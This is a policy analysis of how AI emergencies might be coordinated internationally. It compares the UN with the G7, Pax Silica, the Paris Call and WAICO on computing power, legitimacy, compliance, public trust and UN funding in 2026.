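China is the most powerful supporter of a central UN role. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony" by major powers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is weaker than support for any particular form of it.

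*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes a fuller argument, recommending a UN-centred framework for AI safety. It bases this on the problems that risks cross borders in ways no country's regulation can contain and that competing national and regional rules are fragmenting the world's response. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, produced the report through its expert programme, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Many of the contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, but others come from Europe, Brazil, Sri Lanka and the Arab world, and the report is not a statement of Chinese government policy.

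Beijing has good strategic reasons for its position as well. It has a veto in the UN, where many developing countries share its interest in access to AI, but it would be an outsider in a forum led by the United States. Its support also has limits. Hoffman expected China to be among the critics of the Emergency Platform, and Beijing is promoting a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. "UN-centred" could mean an organisation that helps countries acquire AI and holds annual debates. The important question in an emergency is whether China would report a serious incident in one of its own laboratories within hours and let outsiders examine the records, and none of these statements commits it to doing so.

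### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He also said countries should be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

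Reporting near misses would also be useful. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from accidents that almost happened, but most existing AI laws require a report only after harm has occurred. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would be valuable as near misses even if a scale ranked them far below an emergency.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that the summit's participants also wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They asked for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in developing countries, and for regional pools of the chips that AI runs on. Their Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in developing countries. That capacity matters in an emergency because a government with no specialists cannot check its own systems after a warning. But it takes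 years to build, and a country under attack would need experts on loan at once.

Guterres gave the Security Council more detail the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and wanted states to use the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation. These measures are mainly preventive. In the reported parts of both speeches, he did not propose an emergency coordinator, a notification deadline or a list of containment measures. A framework could therefore meet his request and still leave the UN without a plan for the first day of an emergency.

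The timetable is tight. The Dialogue has one more session, in May 2027, roughly halfway through the year that Guterres allowed. He steps down at the end of 2026, so he will not be in office to push for the result. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. The new Secretary-General could appoint a coordinator and have ODET draft an incident protocol in the first weeks of 2027, without waiting for the framework. Governments would still have to agree to a duty to notify.

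## Is a body open to every state better than an alliance?

UN members are discussing a framework for 193 countries, while governments and companies have set up or proposed at least six smaller groupings on AI. Supporters of the smaller groupings expect a few capable allies to respond to an emergency faster than the whole world could. Supporters of the UN reply that the harm would reach countries outside any alliance, and that governments are more likely to cooperate with a body in which they have a say. Both sides overstate their case, but an alliance is better placed to stop an AI system at its source, and a universal body is better placed to warn the states it could harm.

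### The groupings at the end of 2026

| Grouping | Members | Purpose | Emergency function |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Coordination among large, rich democracies | None yet; ministers have discussed a high-level group |
| Sam Altman's proposed forum | The US as leader, other democracies, independent experts | Standards, analysis of risks, access to models | None proposed |
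| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya | Shared methods for testing AI | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Commitments on testing, alerts and shutdown | Shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadline |
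| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Access to AI, cooperation and common rules | None |

The G7 comes closest to having an emergency role. Its leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026 and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. They told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most advanced models could affect financial stability (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The allies had a pressing reason to want one, because the US government had shut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns a week before the summit (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).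 The leaders did not agree on a joint declaration about access (Newswav, *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*).

The G7's digital ministers went further on 20 October. Their chair's statement raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when a serious, fast-moving development in advanced AI affects several sectors at once (Akinai 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Digital policy officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and diplomats now work through separate channels. The new group would connect these channels, and could call the meetings that nobody called during the summer's incidents. But the ministers have not decided to create it.

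Two other G7 plans are at an equally early stage. Finance ministers plan tabletop exercises on AI risks but have set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Karadeglija reported in September that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (*Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

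The idea for Altman's forum came out of the lunch at Évian. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called there for a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Two weeks later Altman set out his idea in the *Financial Times*. Governments and independent experts would agree on standards and assess risks, and countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane had described the forum at Évian as a space for "different democratic countries". His later post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), presented a US federal law, which Congress has not passed, as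 the foundation for the international effort.

Altman cited aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Two of these are odd precedents for an alliance of democracies, because nearly every country belongs to the UN's aviation agency and the Soviet Union was a founding member of the nuclear agency.

Pax Silica and the International Network are more specialised. According to Tanner and colleagues, the US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains, and ten partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. Several participants in the expert discussion they summarised asked what the initiative offered, since it had no public roadmap. The International Network, formerly the network of AI safety institutes, does not include China. Its members develop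 common ways of measuring what models can do. They employ some of the people an investigation would need, but the network has no mandate to investigate an emergency.

President Emmanuel Macron's office released the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. About 50 participants in earlier talks with Macron had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the text (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). So did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six other companies. They promised shared alerts, shutdown mechanisms and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the French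 safety group CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

WAICO is harder to classify, because any state may apply to join but no Western power has done so. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists them as China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 12 other Asian countries and 10 African ones. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues heard said that few African states had taken part, which seems inconsistent with Stan's count.

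Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, 38 countries had signed, and Xinhua reported that China had been the first to ratify. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with very few members.

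WAICO's members will try to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Two thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 38 signatories joined, a meeting of 26 could take a decision with 18 votes, less than half of the membership. In theory, WAICO could therefore decide faster than a body that required unanimity. But its founding agreement limits it to civilian AI. Xinhua reports that its priorities are building capacity in developing countries, practical cooperation in technology and industry, and support for the UN's role. Xinhua also reports that membership will not place unnecessary limits on a country's AI development. WAICO's aims include addressing AI risks together, but its listed functions do not include responding to an emergency.

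### Who has the computers

Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. That leaves about 10% for everyone else. These shares limit how much of that computing power each arrangement could cover.

| States taking part | Largest possible share of this computing power |
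|---|---|
| The United States and China | 90% |
| Every country except China | 85% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% |
| All 193 UN members | 100% |

An alliance without China would leave out one of the two largest holders. WAICO could reach at most a quarter of the total without the United States. A universal body could include both countries, but the other 191 UN members would add only ten percentage points to their combined share. Those 191 states do have most of the world's hospitals, power stations and people.

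These figures matter most when somebody has to switch off an AI system running in a large data centre. They matter much less once an agent has spread to rented machines, or when anyone can download the model, because a copy can run on hardware far too small to be on the list. The figures also don't show where the victims would be.

The shares are also approximate. The research group Epoch AI published the same percentages in 2025, using a dataset that it estimated covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. A machine's location also does not determine who controls it. American companies own data centres abroad, and the US government can order those companies to act even where it cannot order the local government to.

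### The best case for an alliance

A small group has fewer governments to persuade, which matters a great deal if all of them have to agree. If each government independently had a 98% chance of accepting a proposed measure within a day, the chance that all would accept it in that time would fall with every government added. The 98% is an invented figure, but the same would be true of any chance short of certainty.

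| Governments that must all agree | Chance of agreement within a day |
|---|---|
| 7 (the G7) | 87% |
| 24 (Pax Silica) | 62% |
| 38 (WAICO) | 46% |
| 193 (the UN) | 2% |

Allies can also share more information with each other. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, under rules their officials already know. In May 2023 their cyber agencies jointly published the methods of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that had broken into American infrastructure. A country that began working with its partners only during a crisis would probably not be told as much.

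Technical skill is concentrated too. The companies with the strongest public models are American, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An alliance of these countries could send experts to help a victim and pressure a reluctant data centre owner by withholding chips. Wider access to American models would also help G7 countries defend themselves better against cyberattacks by rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Better defences would protect members even if nobody identified the attacker.

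The events of 2026 weaken the case for an alliance in two ways. The United States cut off its closest allies from Anthropic's models without waiting for the G7 to discuss it, so members can't count on shared access. And Australia belongs to both the intelligence partnership and the International Network, but it didn't learn of the Medicare breach any sooner through either, because neither required OpenAI to tell anyone. An alliance would need a duty to notify as much as the UN would, although seven governments with authority over most of the Western AI companies might find it easier to impose one.

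### Two kinds of legitimacy

A body has legitimacy when others accept its right to decide. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision works.

Suppose the G7 stopped a dangerous AI agent within an hour by having cloud companies suspend a widely used service. Countries that had no part in the decision might accept it because it worked. But if the suspension also shut down hospital systems in Nairobi, Kenyans would want to know who had given the G7 the right to do that, and its success in stopping the agent would not be an adequate answer.

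Output legitimacy is harder to rely on in an emergency because nobody can judge the result beforehand. A body with a long record can draw on that record, as the US Federal Reserve could in 2008, but no organisation has a record in AI emergencies. At the start, acceptance would have to rest on who took part, on the reputation of the experts, or on trust borrowed from an older institution.

Calling a response "multilateral" does not specify which states should take part. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic definition, the coordination of relations among three or more states according to general principles, which a G7 agreement could meet. The UN differs in that membership does not depend on wealth, technical ability or friendship with Washington or Beijing.

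The UN's input legitimacy differs between its organs, though. All 193 states vote in the General Assembly, but 178 of them have no vote in the Security Council, which holds the binding powers. Supporters who praise the UN for including everyone but rely on the Council's powers are crediting the Council with the Assembly's inclusiveness.

### Do the arguments for the UN hold?

**Emergencies can spread beyond an alliance's members.** Attackers can't always control where the harm goes. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It also disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it reached the Russian state-controlled oil company Rosneft. An alliance of every intended target would still have left out some of the victims.

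Countries harmed by an AI emergency mainly need a warning in time, so they don't necessarily all have to help make decisions. Allies can warn countries outside the alliance if they know whom to call. On 26 December 2004, scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected the earthquake off Sumatra without help from the countries around the Indian Ocean, and sent a bulletin to Pacific countries within about 15 minutes. They at first underestimated the earthquake's size, and when they realised the danger they had no established contacts in the Indian Ocean countries. The waves took roughly two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India. About 230,000 people died, some of them on coasts so close to the earthquake that no warning could have arrived in time. Governments then built a warning system for the Indian Ocean through UNESCO, a UN agency.

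**Every state has a seat.** The main evidence comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, belonged to none. Most of those 118 were in the developing world.

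The advisory body counted only initiatives outside the UN, which was bound to make the UN look inclusive by comparison. The count left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, for example, which all of UNESCO's members adopted. It is also two years old, and the Global Dialogue and WAICO have since given many of these states a forum. But the count does show that the existing small groups overlap heavily, so a state outside one of them is usually outside the others and could miss a warning from all of them.

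Secretary-General António Guterres made the same argument at WAICO's launch. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Membership helps a country less if it has no experts to send. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant AI initiatives. A small diplomatic mission in New York cannot judge on its own whether a model has caused a power cut.

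**Extraordinary measures need review.** The UN's record gives it little advantage here, because it made slow progress on appeals against al-Qaeda sanctions. Most G7 countries have courts that can strike down a government's order, and a company in Tokyo or Berlin could go to one within days. But a hospital in Nairobi that lost its software because of a G7 decision might have no standing in those courts and no government at the G7 to speak for it. A universal body would at least give Kenya a place to demand an explanation, but a right to compensation would require a separate agreement.

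**Poorer states get help.** The COVID-19 pandemic tested this claim, and nearly universal membership could not make up for a few governments' control of vaccines. WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme that about 190 countries and territories joined. They hoped to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half of that. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, a major producer, had restricted exports during its own epidemic.

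The same would be true of AI, where the United States and China have 90% of the largest machines. A UN office could identify who needed help and request it for them, but American or Chinese institutions would have to supply most of it, and they may prefer to do so through their own groupings. Altman's forum would offer access to participants that follow the rules, and WAICO promises training and technology. A poor country might reasonably join both and get more from them than from an underfunded UN office, but it would then depend on a supplier that could withdraw its help.

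### Objections to a body of 193 members

The most common complaint is that consensus takes too long. In the invented example, agreement is unlikely because it must be unanimous. If two thirds of the 193 states were enough, agreement would be practically certain, and the chance would stay above 99% even if each government were only 75% likely to say yes. Real governments influence one another and vote in blocs, so the true chance would be lower, but the voting rule would still matter far more than the number of members.

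Majority voting has a long history in technical organisations. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* explains that states gave up their vetoes most readily when an organisation had limited authority and technical experts ran it. The International Labour Organization used majority rule even between the world wars, when the League of Nations required unanimity on many questions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use weighted voting, which gives large contributors more say.

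States can also agree in advance that a measure will start automatically. The International Energy Agency's founders did this for oil shortages in 1974. Once the secretariat found that supplies had fallen below a set threshold, emergency measures would take effect unless members voted by a special majority to stop them. If members delayed, the measures would go ahead. But states must trust whoever makes the finding, and an AI emergency is much harder to measure than an oil shortfall. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on whether to shut down one of its own models.

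Large bodies and small groups both produce weak texts. Critics also expect this of large bodies, and UN negotiators did scale back the Emergency Platform at each stage. But the Paris Call had only 16 signatories and still contains the qualifier "where appropriate", and the seven leaders at Évian could not agree on a declaration about access. Texts become weak when important participants don't want to be bound, and a small group includes some of the most reluctant. Leaving them out helps only if the group can manage without them. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

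A more serious problem is that an authoritarian member could use a declared AI emergency as a pretext to cut off the internet, or learn from a warning how to attack someone. Members can misuse Interpol, the police organisation with 196 member countries, in a similar way. In November 2018, Thai police detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer and critic of Bahrain's government, because Bahrain had obtained an Interpol notice against him. Australia had already recognised him as a refugee, so the notice broke Interpol's own rules. Interpol cancelled it within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

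A universal AI body would therefore need staff to check requests before passing them on. Excluding authoritarian states would remove this risk but create another, because an emergency could begin in one of their laboratories. In 1986, Europe needed a warning from the Soviet Union because the Chernobyl reactor was there. The alliances are also less democratic than their supporters suggest. Bahrain signed the Paris Call, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. At the lunch in Évian, Altman sat between Trump and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, and promoted a forum that Lehane described as being for democracies.

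The last objection is that nobody can share secrets with 193 states. This is right about technical details, such as an unrepaired flaw or a model's weaknesses, but less convincing about warnings, because a government can follow an instruction to disconnect a service without knowing exactly why. Computer security teams already separate the two with the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels information by how far a recipient may pass it on. Information marked "red" stays with the individuals who receive it, while anyone may publish information marked "clear". A coordinating body could send the details to a few investigators and the instructions to every state.

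That would only partly solve the problem. A skilled attacker can sometimes work out a flaw from the repair, and a government that receives only instructions has to take them on trust. But secrecy among a few also has dangers. The US National Security Agency discovered the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited, and kept it to itself. In April 2017, a month before the attack, unknown hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Many of the computers WannaCry infected belonged to America's allies.

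### Does legitimacy make governments comply?

Input legitimacy matters in an emergency only if governments' willingness to follow a good instruction depends on who gives it. The political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes three reasons why a state might follow an international rule: it fears punishment, it sees an advantage, or it believes the rule is legitimate. All three can operate at once, which makes the effect of legitimacy hard to isolate.

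Hurd's best evidence is the UN sanctions on Libya. In 1992 the Security Council banned flights to and from the country to make it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Many African governments came to think the sanctions were unfair, because Libya had offered to accept a trial in a neutral country. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the flight ban unless Britain and the United States accepted such a trial by September. Both accepted in August. The ban was legally binding throughout, yet states became unwilling to enforce it once they no longer thought it fair. Libya had also spent years courting African leaders, so self-interest may explain part of the change.

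The fight against money laundering suggests that an alliance can get other countries to follow its rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes how the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards, and how the task force could blacklist countries that ignored them. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories, most of which had played no part in writing its rules. By 2006 all of them had made enough changes to be removed. They complied because their banks needed access to the world's main financial centres. An alliance that controlled access to advanced chips and models might have similar power over many countries, though much less over China, which has its own models. But the listed countries took years to comply, and the threat of losing access would help in an emergency only if governments had already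 changed their laws because of it.

WHO's experience shows that including every state is not enough to make them follow a body's advice either. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, its emergency committee advised against general bans on travel or trade. More than 50 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond this advice, according to Rhymer and Speare (2017). Almost all of them were parties to the regulations under which the committee gave it. They had a say in the rules, but their voters were frightened, and closing a border to distant countries seemed to have few drawbacks.

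States are more likely to comply with a universal body when it asks for something easy. The Security Council's counter-terrorism order of September 2001 also required every state to report on its measures, and by 2003 all 191 members had sent at least one report. Writing a report takes a government little effort, and the United States was pressing for them, so this is weak evidence that states respected the Council's authority.

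Compliance research is also hard to interpret because, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996, states tend to sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance among an organisation's members may therefore show only that they chose an undemanding organisation. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents different descriptions of organisations. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran such experiments in four countries and found that both fair procedures and good results raised people's confidence in international organisations. But they measured citizens' opinions, and a minister deciding whether to disconnect a port in an emergency may behave differently.

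This evidence suggests that legitimacy matters most when a measure is burdensome, lasts for some time, and depends on a government that nobody can easily force. Suppose a rogue agent were running in a Malaysian data centre and attacking only American companies. Malaysia's government would lose business by shutting the centre down and might face criticism at home for obeying Washington. Complying with a request from a body that Malaysia belonged to would be easier to defend, particularly if the shutdown lasted for weeks. If the agent were attacking Malaysian hospitals instead, the government would act on a credible warning from almost anyone.

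### What inclusion costs in time

Adding members greatly slows some tasks but barely affects others. An automatic message reaches 193 contact points as quickly as seven, as long as the contact points exist.

| Task | Delay from adding many states | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Almost none, if contact points are ready | Protection for states outside the alliances |
| Finding the cause | Small, if a few investigators do the work | Records from victims, and acceptance of the result |
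| Stopping a system in a large data centre | Large, if all must agree | Little, unless the centre is on their territory |
| Stopping copies that have spread | Moderate | Legal power over machines in their own countries |
| Helping victims | Small | Knowledge of who needs help, but few resources |

The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, sees a similar tension in the G7's recent changes. It says they may have made the group more responsive, but that they raise profound questions about legitimacy and representation. Those questions are more pressing when outsiders would bear the consequences, as with a cloud service that hospitals use around the world, than when the G7 only rehearses its own banks' defences. Chesterman and Hall want an agency for all countries, but they would start with a coalition of committed states because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis".

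Admitting most of the states missing from an alliance would not slow it down much. If the G7's digital ministers admitted Fiji, Ghana and Uruguay to a warning system tomorrow, they would only have three more contacts to keep up to date. Admitting China would slow the alliance more, because American and Chinese officials would withhold intelligence from each other and examine every proposal for a hidden advantage. Yet China is the only absent state whose help would be indispensable if the dangerous system were running on its machines. The choice between an alliance and a universal body therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China should belong to the same organisation. The current coalitions may be making matters worse. Several of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together harden the division of AI governance into two camps.

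## How far does falling confidence in international institutions weaken the UN option?

People who doubt that the UN could handle an AI emergency often cite a loss of confidence in it. This may mean that the public no longer trusts the UN, that governments no longer fund it or take part in it, or that it no longer works. These problems don't always occur together. In a 2026 survey, only 36% of Japanese adults viewed the UN favourably, compared with 54% of Americans. Yet Japan is the third-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, while the United States owes about 90% of the unpaid dues to that budget. The US government's attitude is a much bigger obstacle to emergency coordination than public opinion is, and it would be an obstacle for a new body too.

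### Public trust

The largest recent survey, by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, covered 45,658 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports that across these countries, a median of 55% viewed the UN favourably and a median of 37% viewed it unfavourably. Favourable views ranged from 74% in Sweden to 18% in Israel.

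Favourable views had fallen in ten countries and risen only in Sri Lanka since Pew last asked the question a year or two earlier. In the other 24 countries with an earlier result, the change was too small to rule out chance.

The 2025 median was higher, at 61%, but Pew Research Center surveyed only 25 countries that year, so the two medians are not directly comparable. The country figures in Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) show that the median for those same 25 countries also fell, from 61% to 55%, and the simple average fell by about four points. The figure was lower in 22 of the 25. Most of these changes could individually be due to chance, but so many in the same direction suggest a real, modest decline.

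| Country | 2013 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 76% | 70% | 80% | 74% | 72% |
| Germany | 66% | 65% | 61% | 70% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 64% | 68% | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| Nigeria | 69% | 58% | 69% | 80% | 63% |
| South Korea | 84% | 82% | 75% | 74% | 61% |
| United States | 58% (by phone) | 59% (by phone) | 52% | 57% | 54% |
| France | 63% | 62% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
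| South Africa | 51% | 53% | 44% | 57% | 49% |
| Japan | 45% | 47% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Turkey | 24% | 28% | 33% | 32% | 32% |

Over a longer period, confidence has not fallen everywhere. The UN is about as popular in Britain and Germany as it was in 2013, and more popular in Turkey, though most Turks still dislike it. Its approval in Nigeria dropped 17 points in one year, but in 2026 was still higher than in 2019. The decline is clearest in France, Japan and South Korea. South Korea's 2026 result is the lowest since Pew began asking in 2007.

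The public relations firm Edelman found a similar pattern in its yearly survey of trust. *Is Public Trust in the UN Falling?*, a Vision of Humanity article by two International Peace Institute researchers, cites Edelman's figures showing that trust in the UN fell in 23 of 27 countries between late 2021 and late 2024. The decline only returned trust to roughly its 2018 level, and 58% of respondents still trusted the UN. People trusted it more than they trusted national governments, the International Monetary Fund or the European Union.

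Trust in other institutions had been falling too. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of people who rated their government as competent and ethical fell by more than ten percentage points, according to Vision of Humanity. More recently, trust in national institutions has held steady. Edelman (2026) surveyed almost 34,000 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025 and found that average trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations was 57%, one point higher than the year before. Far more people trusted scientists (76%) than government leaders (49%), so a coordinating body might do well to have scientists explain an AI emergency to the public.

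Polls on who should govern AI provide little direct evidence about the UN. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively, but did not ask about the UN. A median of 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, compared parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. If an international investigator fell into the same middle range, Americans would be more likely to believe that an incident was an accident if the investigator said so than if Beijing did, and Chinese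 citizens would likewise be more likely to believe the investigator than Washington.

These results are good enough for the tasks that depend on the public. Most people would hear about an AI emergency from their own government or broadcaster, and the UN would mainly need governments to accept its warnings. A minister in Kenya or Germany would probably lose little support by acting on a UN warning. In Israel or Turkey, a minister might be wiser to present the same advice as the government's own.

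### Membership and money

The US government has withdrawn much more support than the American public has. The United States left WHO in January 2026. The same month, President Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies. The US exit from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, takes effect at the end of December. But in 2024, 59% of Americans thought their country benefited from belonging to WHO, and 60% wanted it to pay its UN peacekeeping dues on time and in full, according to Vision of Humanity.

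The United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, paying 22%, compared with 20% for China and 6.9% for Japan. On 30 September 2026 Washington owed $4.26 billion, including $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to a congressional research report summarised in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Some of this debt has built up because a law Congress passed in 1994 caps the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, while the UN charges 26.15%. A friendlier president would therefore not settle the whole debt.

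Other governments resent how much one member owes the UN. Uruguay complained on behalf of the G77 that a member with the means to pay owed a disproportionate share of the debt (United Nations, 2026). An Indian diplomat told a General Assembly committee in October that one country owed over 90% of regular-budget arrears, according to PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

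China, which wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, has a better record but pays late. In July it had yet to pay most of its 2026 dues. It still owed about $430 million, and only 119 of the 193 members had paid, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

That month the UN expected to run out of cash by the end of August. Its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, planned to keep the September meeting of world leaders going by "scrounging around and stopping other payments". One cause was a 75-year-old rule that made the UN credit unspent money to its members, including money they had never paid in. The General Assembly suspended the rule for four years, which spared the UN from returning $420 million in January 2027. Ramanathan compared the decision to getting a damaged boat to shore for repair, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*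 (2026).

The United States then paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September and $102 million for peacekeeping. The larger payment covered less than a fifth of what it owed, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. Experts had warned that the country could lose its General Assembly vote in January, which is the penalty for any member whose arrears reach two years' dues. The penalty does not apply in the Security Council, so a member that paid nothing would keep its veto.

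The UN has also cut spending. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* puts the 2026 regular budget $270 million below the previous year's. Under the UN80 reform programme, the UN's central staff has lost 3,116 posts, and managers are moving others to cheaper cities, mainly Nairobi. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a slightly smaller budget for 2027, but told governments that efficiency could not make up for unpaid dues, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

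An office to receive and pass on AI warnings would cost very little by comparison. Keeping three people on duty at all hours would take 16 staff, since a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,700 of them. At $250,000 each, the staff would cost $4 million a year. Secure communications and exercises might bring the total to $10 million, which is 0.3% of the UN's regular budget. These costs are assumptions, but even if the true total were three times as high, a few interested governments could pay for the office voluntarily.

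The cost of an emergency desk is therefore a weak objection to using the UN. Unreliable funding is a more serious one, because the desk has to be staffed every night and the UN nearly missed ordinary payments in 2026. Governments would be wise to put several years' money for the desk in a separate fund. Helping states without AI specialists would cost far more, and the loss of American money would severely affect that work.

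### What governments say about AI

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, Trump opposed any "globalist scheme" for governing AI. He wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", but said the United States would watch it closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI, whether in the Council or in other forums, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

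In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the panel's only job is to assess research.

Most other governments want the UN to discuss AI. In the General Assembly's 2026 general debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. But mentioning AI does not imply support for a UN emergency role. South Korea's president spoke mainly about sharing AI's benefits, France's president wanted every region to have its own models and the means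 to audit them, and Trump discussed AI but rejected global control.

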